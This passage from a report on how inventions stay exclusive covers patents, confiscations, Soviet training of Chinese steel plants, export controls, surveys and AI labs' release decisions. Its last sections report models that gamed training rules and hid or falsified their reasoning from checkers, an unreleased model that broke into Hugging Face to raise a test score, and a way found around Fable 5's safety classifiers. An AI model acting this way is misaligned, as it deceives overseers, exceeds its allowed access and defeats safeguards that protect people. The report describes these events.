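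Anyone could already read these patents, so the study measures the effect of permission to use them, not of revealing a secret. Bell had usually charged only 1 to 6 per cent of the selling price for a licence, so a small inventor may have gained as much from not having to negotiate with the world's largest company as from saving the fee.

The increase began in 1955, a year before the settlement, which would normally suggest that the settlement did not cause it. Watzinger and colleagues explain that during talks with the government in 1954, Bell had offered to license its patents, so companies could anticipate this. Companies that did not benefit from the settlement showed no similar rise, which makes a general surge of interest in Bell's technology a less likely explanation.

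About 42 per cent of the patents concerned telecommunications, where the licences had no measurable effect. The published version (Watzinger et al., 2020) reports the same split. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made, so a free licence to make telephones was worth little to other companies. Bell could therefore lose control of the inventions and keep the market, as Teece's account of complementary assets would suggest.

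Having to license its patents did Bell little harm. It did somewhat less follow-up work on the patented inventions and moved its research towards telecommunications, the main business the settlement still allowed. But Bell was a monopoly whose profits regulators controlled, so its mild reaction is a poor guide to how a company that depends on selling its inventions would respond.

### Taking Germany's chemical patents

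During the First World War the US government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from enemy owners, including German companies, and between 1919 and 1926 it let American firms license 727 of them. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compares 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which firms took at least one licence with about 6,900 in which they took none. The data cover nearly 129,000 American patents from 1875 to 1939. After the war, American inventors patented 20 to 25 per cent more in the licensed fields than expected from the unlicensed fields.

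American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow. Moser and Voena think the firms more likely picked fields where Americans were weak, which would make the estimate too low. Their result was similar when they counted the patents that firms could have licensed instead of those that firms did license. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no increase in patenting in the same fields.

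The gains came slowly. Firms took most of the licences by 1922, but the largest rise in patent applications began only around 1928. The patents left out information needed to make the products. The German company BASF had described the temperatures and pressures for making ammonia in detail but not the catalysts, the substances that make the reaction work. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the confiscated German patents. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired the German firm Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the government had jailed or deported the German supervisors and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

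The loss of their patents did not drive the Germans out of the American market for long. German inventors obtained 259 American patents in these branches of chemistry in 1911, only 32 in 1919, and 353 in 1930. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention inside Germany was 28 per cent higher in fields where the Americans had licensed patents. One possible explanation is that new competitors pushed German firms to invent more. Because the confiscation followed a world war, firms could treat it as a one-off. If governments took patents regularly, inventors would have more reason to give up inventing or keep their methods secret.

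### Machines with and without training

Winthrop's experience with Bayer's machines is only one case, but Soviet aid to China allows a test across 304 steel plants. Giorcelli and Li found that the benefit of Soviet machines faded unless Soviet experts had also trained the staff. The comparison is convincing because chance strongly affected which plants received machines and experts. Factory fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China, and some experts set out late because their interpreters were slow to learn Chinese.

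Three of the plants, in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to be copies of the same Soviet plant in Volgograd. In 1957 the Soviet Union shipped blast furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The experts reached Baotou in 1958 and had to go home before they could visit Tangshan. Clark, a specialist on Soviet and Chinese industry, toured all three plants in the early 1960s.

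| Soviet aid received by 1960 | Steel plants | Example | What Clark found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and training | 98 | Baotou | Systematic quality control and good steel |
| Machines only | 91 | Tangshan | Modern equipment, many flaws and a great deal of scrap |
| Neither | 115 | Taiyuan | A new building with equipment from the 1930s |

The plants with machines alone did no better than the unaided ones for the first two years, probably because their staff were still learning to use the equipment. The machines-only plants' lead in output over the unaided plants peaked at 12 per cent in the seventh year. The trained plants were already 8 per cent ahead of the machines-only plants after two years.

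The trained plants' lead was still growing after forty years. The original machines were long obsolete by then, so knowing how to operate them cannot explain the lead. The experts were supposed to stay for about three years, and they taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as how to plan production. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and adopted modern machinery to replace the Soviet equipment. After China opened to trade in 1978, they exported more high-quality steel than the others and relied much less on Western machines. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive, but the suppliers and customers of plants that had received only machines did not.

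A seller who supplies machines without training therefore gives the buyer a temporary gain, but one who also trains the buyer's engineers may help create a lasting competitor. The gap between plants with and without training might have been smaller in a more open economy. Until 1978, a Chinese plant without training could not simply turn to Western experts, and unlike semiconductor companies in California, which hired each other's staff, it had little chance of hiring engineers away from Baotou.

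The figures also come from a command economy, in which managers had an incentive to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li argue that others in the steel industry checked these internal reports closely and that the plants' customers could count the steel they received. False figures would produce this result only if they favoured the trained plants. That seems unlikely after the quarrel with Moscow, when Chinese leaders wanted to show that they could manage without Soviet help.

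### American satellites after 1999

Export controls should allow similar tests, because they restrict some products but not others. The best-known example is the American satellite industry, but the evidence there is much weaker.

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Congress had demanded tighter rules because it feared Chinese espionage. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) reported that the American share of the world market then fell from 75 to 45 per cent in less than two years, according to the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group. But Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) cites the same association for a share of 61 per cent in 2000 and 41 per cent in 2005. The two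 figures for 2000 can both be right only if the association measured the market in different ways. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* puts the earlier share at 63 per cent in 1996–98, which would make the fall much smaller.

Estimates of the lost sales vary just as widely. The Space Review put them at $2.5 billion to $6 billion over the first several years, based partly on conversations with satellite executives. The Aerospace Industries Association, another trade group, put the cost at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. The companies behind these estimates wanted the government to relax the rules.

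There is better evidence of how the rules could have cost American companies sales. The French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, one with no parts covered by the American arms regulations, and its market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. Foreign companies also learned to make components they had once bought from Americans. One person in the industry told Via Satellite that without the rules "nobody would have developed their own star tracker", a device that works out which way a satellite is pointing.

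The State Department blamed the decline partly on stronger competition and on technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Demand for satellites also slumped when the telecommunications boom ended. In a 2014 Commerce Department survey of the space industry, summarised by Nelson, export controls were not among the ten problems that most threatened firms' survival. Regulation in general was, and larger firms mentioned export controls more often. The survey could not reach firms that had already gone out of business.

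None of these sources compares satellites with similar American products that stayed under the old rules, so none can separate the effect of the rules from everything else that happened after 1999. American companies very probably lost some sales because of the rules, but nobody has shown that the rules caused most of the decline.

### Firms affected by the chip controls

The controls on chips since October 2022 are hard to study for a similar reason. The CSIS study found no substantial evidence that they harmed innovation, but it had no good comparison group, so it could not separate their effect from that of the AI boom, which began weeks later with ChatGPT.

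Controls on individual Chinese firms offer a better comparison, because they affect some American suppliers and not others. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani et al., 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value. Their profits and employment also fell, and they did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. But most of those controls came before 2022, and a fall in share prices measures what investors expected.

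The effect on Chinese firms is even harder to measure, because the Chinese government has subsidised many of the firms that the United States restricted. If such a firm spends more on research after a ban, the subsidy may be the cause.

US export controls may now push foreign customers away from American AI companies, as they pushed satellite buyers towards ITAR-free satellites. When the US government required licences for foreign access to two AI models in June 2026, the developer could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski advise other countries to protect themselves partly by using open-weight models, which a foreign government cannot switch off.

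### The price of secrecy and the value of a decisive weapon

An owner who keeps an invention secret loses licence fees and any improvements that other people would have made. Losing the improvements can matter a lot to a company that uses its own invention heavily, as AT&T did with the transistor. It matters less to a company that can make most of them itself or with a few trusted partners.

When a government imposes secrecy, the people who decide on it are not the ones it harms. During the Second World War, four agencies reviewed inventions for the US Patent Office. Any one of them could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the office would lift the secrecy order. One official wrote at the time that the "natural tendency" was to be cautious and leave the order in place. The agencies would have shared the blame for a leak, while too much secrecy mainly hurt small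 firms.

These losses could still be worth accepting for a technology that gives its owner military dominance, but we cannot tell from these studies whether they are. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept them secret after 1945 and they differed from the rest in other ways. About a quarter of the other secret applications he identified had not become patents by 1979, because their owners had abandoned them or the government still kept them secret. Two of them, both on ciphers, became patents only in 2000. The most sensitive inventions are therefore the most likely to be missing from his data.

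Gross's method also cannot detect the main benefit of military secrecy. If the secrecy orders kept an enemy from improving its radar, they made every American firm safer, including those with no secret inventions. A comparison between American firms can show how secrecy harmed some of them, but it misses any benefit they all shared equally. Bell's telephone patents, German dyes and Chinese steel are even less like a weapon that could decide a war. A government might reasonably accept every loss Gross measured to keep such a weapon to itself for a few more years. Whether secrecy would gain it those years depends mostly on how close its rivals already are, which none of these studies measured.

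## Surveys of firms and statistics across countries

Court orders and confiscations have opened or restricted access to only a few kinds of invention. To find out what protects inventions in ordinary business, economists have asked the people who run industrial research. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 American lines of business. The executives rated each method of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They answered for their industry as a whole, so none of them had to reveal their own company's practices.

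Cohen, Nelson and Walsh's *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) reports a similar survey, run from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994. It analyses answers from 1,165 of the 1,478 laboratories that responded. This time, managers estimated the percentage of their own recent innovations that each method had effectively protected.

| Method | Yale, products (1–7) | Yale, processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
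|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing capability | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

### Why patents came near the bottom

Firms in both surveys rated patents poorly, mainly because competitors could legally invent around them. Patents worked best for chemicals, especially drugs. In the Yale survey, drug makers rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, while computer makers rated them 3.4. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical, while lawyers can argue for years about whether two complicated machines work the same way. Even chemical firms sometimes patent one part of an invention and keep another part secret, as BASF did with its catalysts.

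Secrecy works better for processes than for products, because a firm has to show its products to customers but can keep strangers out of its factory. AT&T, for example, announced the transistor but at first kept its method of purifying germanium secret. The high scores for sales, service and manufacturing also support Teece's account of complementary assets.

The Yale survey also found that firms in industries with effective patents learned about each other's technology mainly through licences and published patents, while firms in industries with weak patents relied more on reverse engineering. This is only a correlation between executives' opinions, but it fits the prediction, based on Arrow's argument, that firms will license more where patents are strong.

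Secrecy rose sharply in the rankings between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy was among the top two ways to protect products in none of these industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, and the surveys used different scales. But the wording of the questions probably did not favour secrecy, because Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time ranked it last among the main methods.

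The US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, has since put similar questions to a much wider range of companies. Answering is compulsory, but only 71 per cent of the sample replied in 2023. NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* reports that in 2022, 45.5 per cent of companies that did or funded research called trade secrets very important, while 28.1 per cent said the same of utility patents, the usual kind for inventions. The difference was small among drug companies (65 against 59 per cent) and large among software publishers (45 against 16 per cent). The agency did not ask about lead time, so these figures cannot show whether it still matters more than secrecy.

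All three surveys depend on what managers know and are willing to say. A manager who hasn't noticed a leak will report that secrecy works. The surveys also weight each innovation or company equally. As Cohen and colleagues point out, patents could protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations but nine tenths of the total value.

### How soon rivals know, and how soon they can copy

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly information reached their rivals. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked. Rivals will often know about a three-year development project, then, before it is half finished.

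Firms take longer to copy a rival's new product than to find out about it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that imitation cost, on average, about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. Rivals had imitated about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years.

The Yale survey had similar results. In 89 of 129 lines of business, the typical executive thought a rival would need one to three years to match a major unpatented product. For patented products, many of the estimates rose to three to five years. Patents added about 40 percentage points to the cost of copying a drug, but only 7 to 15 points for major electronic products. In a few industries, patents made copying cheaper or quicker, probably because the published patent documents helped imitators.

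These times are close to those in some of the case histories. The Soviet Union needed less than three years to copy the Nene and four years to build an atomic bomb. China struggled with fighter engines for far longer. Some survey answers hint at similar difficulty, since makers of guided missiles thought their products very expensive to copy even though they rated patents as ineffective. Executives in most industries also believed that typically only three to five firms could match a major innovation. So "a rival" in these surveys means a capable competitor with its own laboratory, and the times are weak evidence of how long a beginner would take.

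Managers value lead time highly even when rivals learn the details within a year. In the Yale data, the value of lead time was almost unrelated to how long copying took. A firm that is first can use a short lead to win customers, cut its costs and start on the next version.

The surveys differ most from the histories on how rivals learn. Slater, Fuchs and Liang Mong-song all carried knowledge out in their heads. Executives in the Yale survey rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's technology, and they rated both licensing and reverse engineering above hiring the competitor's researchers. Hiring was rated much higher in some industries than in others. Histories may feature so many defectors because their stories are more memorable than stories about a rival's patient laboratory work. But the survey did not ask about espionage, and few executives would have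 admitted to it.

### Which states help others build the bomb

Governments do not answer surveys about their nuclear secrets, so political scientists look for patterns in what governments have done. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2010) argues that strategy explains transfers of nuclear technology better than the need for money, which many analysts had assumed was poor countries' motive for selling.

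He studied "sensitive" assistance, which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* describes as state-sponsored transfers of bomb designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities to make such material. He reached three main conclusions:

- A state is less likely to help a country that it is much stronger than. A strong state can threaten or invade a weaker one, but not so easily once the weaker one has the bomb.
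- A state is more likely to help a country that shares its enemy.
- A state is less likely to help if it depends on a superpower that objects.

France's help to Israel from 1959 to 1965 fits all three. France was unlikely to fight a war against Israel. Both countries opposed Egypt, which was supporting the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. The United States objected, but France had its own bomb from 1960 and could ignore the objection.

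The theory also helps to explain why the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. A country that can send its forces anywhere loses some freedom of action whenever another country gets the bomb, even a friendly one. The theory does less well at explaining why the Soviet Union gave China nuclear help in the late 1950s, although it was much stronger than China. The two countries had a common enemy in the United States, but the Soviet government soon reconsidered and withdrew its help.

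Britain sold the Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union largely to increase exports, which is a clearer exception to the idea that strategy outweighs money. The sale does not refute Kroenig's argument, because he was writing only about nuclear weapons. It suggests that governments give money more weight when a technology seems less dangerous, and that they can misjudge the danger.

### Does nuclear help lead to weapons?

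Kroenig concludes in *Importing the Bomb* that states are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they receive sensitive assistance, and also if they have more developed industry. Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, makes a broader claim in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat.

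Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more tempting because it trains engineers and supplies equipment. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. His book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) argues that suppliers mostly use civilian help to strengthen alliances and court their enemies' enemies, which resembles Kroenig's view of why states give sensitive help.

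In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller disputes the link between civilian nuclear power and weapons, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Such a programme gives a country technical skill, but it also attracts inspectors and makes the country depend on foreign fuel and parts, which suppliers can cut off. Miller and Fuhrmann could both be partly right, because Miller measured energy programmes and Fuhrmann measured cooperation agreements, which a country can sign without ever building a power station.

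The direction of causation is also uncertain. A government that wants a bomb will look for foreign help, including help it calls peaceful, so its ambition could explain both the help and the weapon. Statistical controls for threats and rivalries only partly remove this problem, because nobody can observe how much a government wants a bomb.

The small number of cases is an even bigger problem. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted little more than a dozen cases of sensitive assistance. The recipients include China, Israel and Pakistan, which built the bomb, and Iraq, Libya and Brazil, which did not. A data set may have thousands of rows, one for each country in each year, but reclassifying two or three cases could change the result. Some classifications are debatable. For example, it is unclear how far Pakistan's government approved of A.Q. Khan's sales. A definition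 limited to state-sponsored transfers also leaves out secrets passed by spies such as Fuchs.

The histories support a modest version of the claim. Foreign help contributed to several countries' nuclear weapons, but it was not always necessary, and Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that stolen plans delayed Pakistan's program. Help probably mattered most where the recipient already had capable engineers, as in the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet training.

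### Money and organisation

States also differ in what they can do with a weapon once they know about it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Cost matters less if the technology also has commercial uses, because civilian buyers then pay for part of its development. Reorganising is hardest for old organisations that experiment little and define their main task narrowly.

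Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and major organisational change. Other navies could see what a carrier looked like and read about how the United States used its carriers in the Second World War. But they also had to pay for ships, aircraft and escorts, and train pilots, deck crews and commanders to work together, so very few have operated carriers on anything like the American scale. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs almost nothing but requires major organisational change. Newer militant groups adopted it, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, mostly did not.

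Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in a third category, expensive but fairly easy for an armed force to absorb. He would therefore expect rich countries to adopt them. Many could have done so but chose not to, which shows that a theory about capacity explains who can adopt an innovation better than it explains who will want to. Organisational capacity is also hard to judge in advance, and a researcher who already knows which forces succeeded may be too ready to call them flexible.

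The theory identifies the need to reorganise as a barrier to using a new weapon effectively. Export controls and secrecy do not create this barrier, and spies cannot easily remove it. A leader may therefore remain the only effective user of a weapon long after others understand it. But the leader can also fail to reorganise. For example, Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but was then overtaken by the United States and Japan.

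### Two centuries of adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over roughly two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The average lag was over a century for steam and motor ships but only about 15 years for personal computers. They attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

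Historical records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with rapid growth that gradually slows, but one starts 20 years later. When use is levelling off in the first country, it will still be rising steeply in the second. Comin and Hobijn could estimate the delay from this difference in the shape of the two curves. The method depends on the paths being alike, and a war or a change of policy can also change a curve's shape.

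Comin and Hobijn's average of 45 years is far longer than the leads over the first outside rival in the case histories, which were mostly shorter than seven years, but the two figures measure different things. The histories record how long the first outsider took to succeed, usually a rich country or a strong laboratory, while Comin and Hobijn average over rich and poor countries. They also measure use, and a country can use computers for decades without being able to make one. Few governments tried to keep railways or telephones from foreigners, so most of the delay must come from other causes, such as poverty, a lack of skills and poor infrastructure.

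Adoption lags have fallen, but a technology can reach every country quickly while a few countries still get most of its benefit. Comin's later research found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling behind in how intensively they use them.

All 15 technologies eventually spread, so the sample cannot show how long a successful owner can keep one exclusive. Patent statistics leave out secrets too. According to the National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026), about 6,500 American secrecy orders were in effect in late 2024, and companies leave many valuable inventions unpatented. Secrecy can also distort the dates of technologies that do enter the data, as it did for public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had invented but kept secret until 1997.

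## What AI developers have released, sold and held back

AI developers explain their decisions in public, to customers, recruits, investors and regulators. Their reasons are therefore easy to find, but they need more checking than the answers in the Yale survey, where executives had little to gain by making their own company look good.

### From open papers to paid access

For most of the 2010s, AI researchers published nearly everything. In 2017, for example, Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper any competitor could use. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", according to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019).

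OpenAI departed from this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could turn a sentence or two into long passages of believable text. It published a version less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young computer scientists from Brown University had already published a model of the same size in August, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI was therefore the only one to have such a model for about six of the nine months it held GPT-2 back.

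OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and began selling access through an API in June 2020. It said that the fees would pay for research, that few outsiders had the computers to run such a large model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. API access also avoids much of the problem Arrow described, since customers can try the model and judge its value without receiving the weights.

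Research papers also became less open. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI openly treated its know-how as a trade secret. It left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety as reasons.

### Microsoft's licence and the AGI clause

OpenAI changed course partly because it was short of money. Kahn reports that the computing for one project, a team of AIs that played the video game Dota 2, cost an estimated several million dollars, and that OpenAI paid its research director more than $1.9 million in 2016. Elon Musk, its largest early donor, reduced his commitment in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

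In return, OpenAI planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft, but only what it called "pre-AGI" technology. Its charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. OpenAI therefore planned from the start to keep control of AGI while selling the technology it developed before then.

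*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies tried to settle when OpenAI would count as having reached AGI, which their contract depended on. According to documents reported in December 2024, they had agreed that this would happen once OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that confirmation or 2030, whichever came first.

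The clause ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however capable they become, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap and regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft apparently let OpenAI sell to Microsoft's competitors in exchange for removing the risk that it would lose the technology just as it became most valuable. This is an inference from the contract, because the companies did not explain the bargain in those terms.

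### Why Meta and Chinese companies gave weights away

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used model, to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That July Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which included Meta's largest rivals, needed special permission. The license also barred everyone from using the model's outputs to improve a competing language model.

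Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his reasons for releasing Llama openly in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. AT&T had been in a similar position with the transistor. Zuckerberg also did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run, and he doubted that American companies could keep their weights from foreign spies, since a model fits on a thumb drive.

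Meta has since changed its policy. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published, because more capable models raised new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, though it said it hoped to release those of later versions. Meta gave safety as its reason, but it was also spending far more on AI by then, so it may have wanted to sell access.

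Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told the news site 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage. He thought his company's real protection was its staff's know-how, and that publishing helped attract good people. Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models, also sells the cloud computing that customers need to run them.

Outsiders suggest further reasons that the companies seldom give. A foreign customer may be unwilling to send data to a server in China but happy to run a Chinese model on its own computers. A company that is short of advanced chips cannot serve many customers itself, so it loses less by letting them run its models on their own chips.

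"Open" and "closed" describe individual models better than they describe companies. Chinese companies have become more selective about which models' weights they publish, but they still publish some. Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, while DeepSeek published those of its V4 in April 2026. OpenAI became slightly more open in August 2025, when it released the weights of two smaller models but withheld those of its best ones.

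### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. In testing, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this ability as the main reason for restricting the model. It could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it.

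Anthropic gave access to Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. One of the partners was Google, which builds competing models, but the terms allowed partners to use Mythos only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme, lists a price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that customers send to the model and $125 per million it produces. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

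Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour safety review that the company had never required before. Anthropic was the only user for a time, but it soon sold access to others it chose.

Some Reddit commenters suspected that the restriction was marketing and recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 on similar grounds (InfoQ, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison disagreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. That could mean that the company was more careful than it had promised to be, or that its policy had not anticipated the danger.

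Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason, since a large model needs a lot of computing and the company may not have had enough to serve everyone. It did not give this reason in April. But in June it planned to include its next model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and said it would restore the model to them when it had the capacity.

### Fable 5 and its hidden limits

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, while approved organisations could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

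Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a dangerous request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It admitted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

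The classifiers also look for attempts at distillation. Anthropic said it had caught large-scale efforts to use Claude's answers to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and warned that the resulting models might have no safeguards. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, but blocking distillation also protects its business.

Anthropic also made Fable 5 give weaker answers, without notifying users, when it detected that they were using it to develop advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, according to the newsletter *Grounded*, and developers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called it "appalling". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and defended the secrecy as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules.

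Anthropic soon apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it. Crypto AG's customers had also bought a product with a hidden weakness. Unlike Crypto AG, Anthropic disclosed the weakness and confined it to one kind of work, which was Anthropic's own line of business.

### The government intervenes

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued the export order that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. The order covered all foreign users, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it no specific details of their concern, but that it understood they were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

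Researchers at Amazon had found the method, which got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99 per cent of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

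Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. He could reimpose them if Anthropic failed to do so, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

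In both cases the developer wanted to sell and the state delayed the sale, as the British government had delayed Rolls-Royce's sale of the Nene. A list of restricted models would therefore be misleading about what the companies wanted.

### Models that stay inside the company

By November 2026 both companies had much stronger models that outsiders could not use. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. The public could read the proofs.

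On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought the companies' unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that got around safety rules to score higher in training, and that hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy the people checking it. Some staff wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

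An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

The article does not show how common these views were, because its sources were anonymous and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But there was already evidence for Anthropic's point about internal models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its own training in July after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve its score on a cybersecurity test.

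### Anthropic's delay and its pause

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had slowed both the training and the release of new models. The two measures affect exclusivity differently.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to guard the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment.

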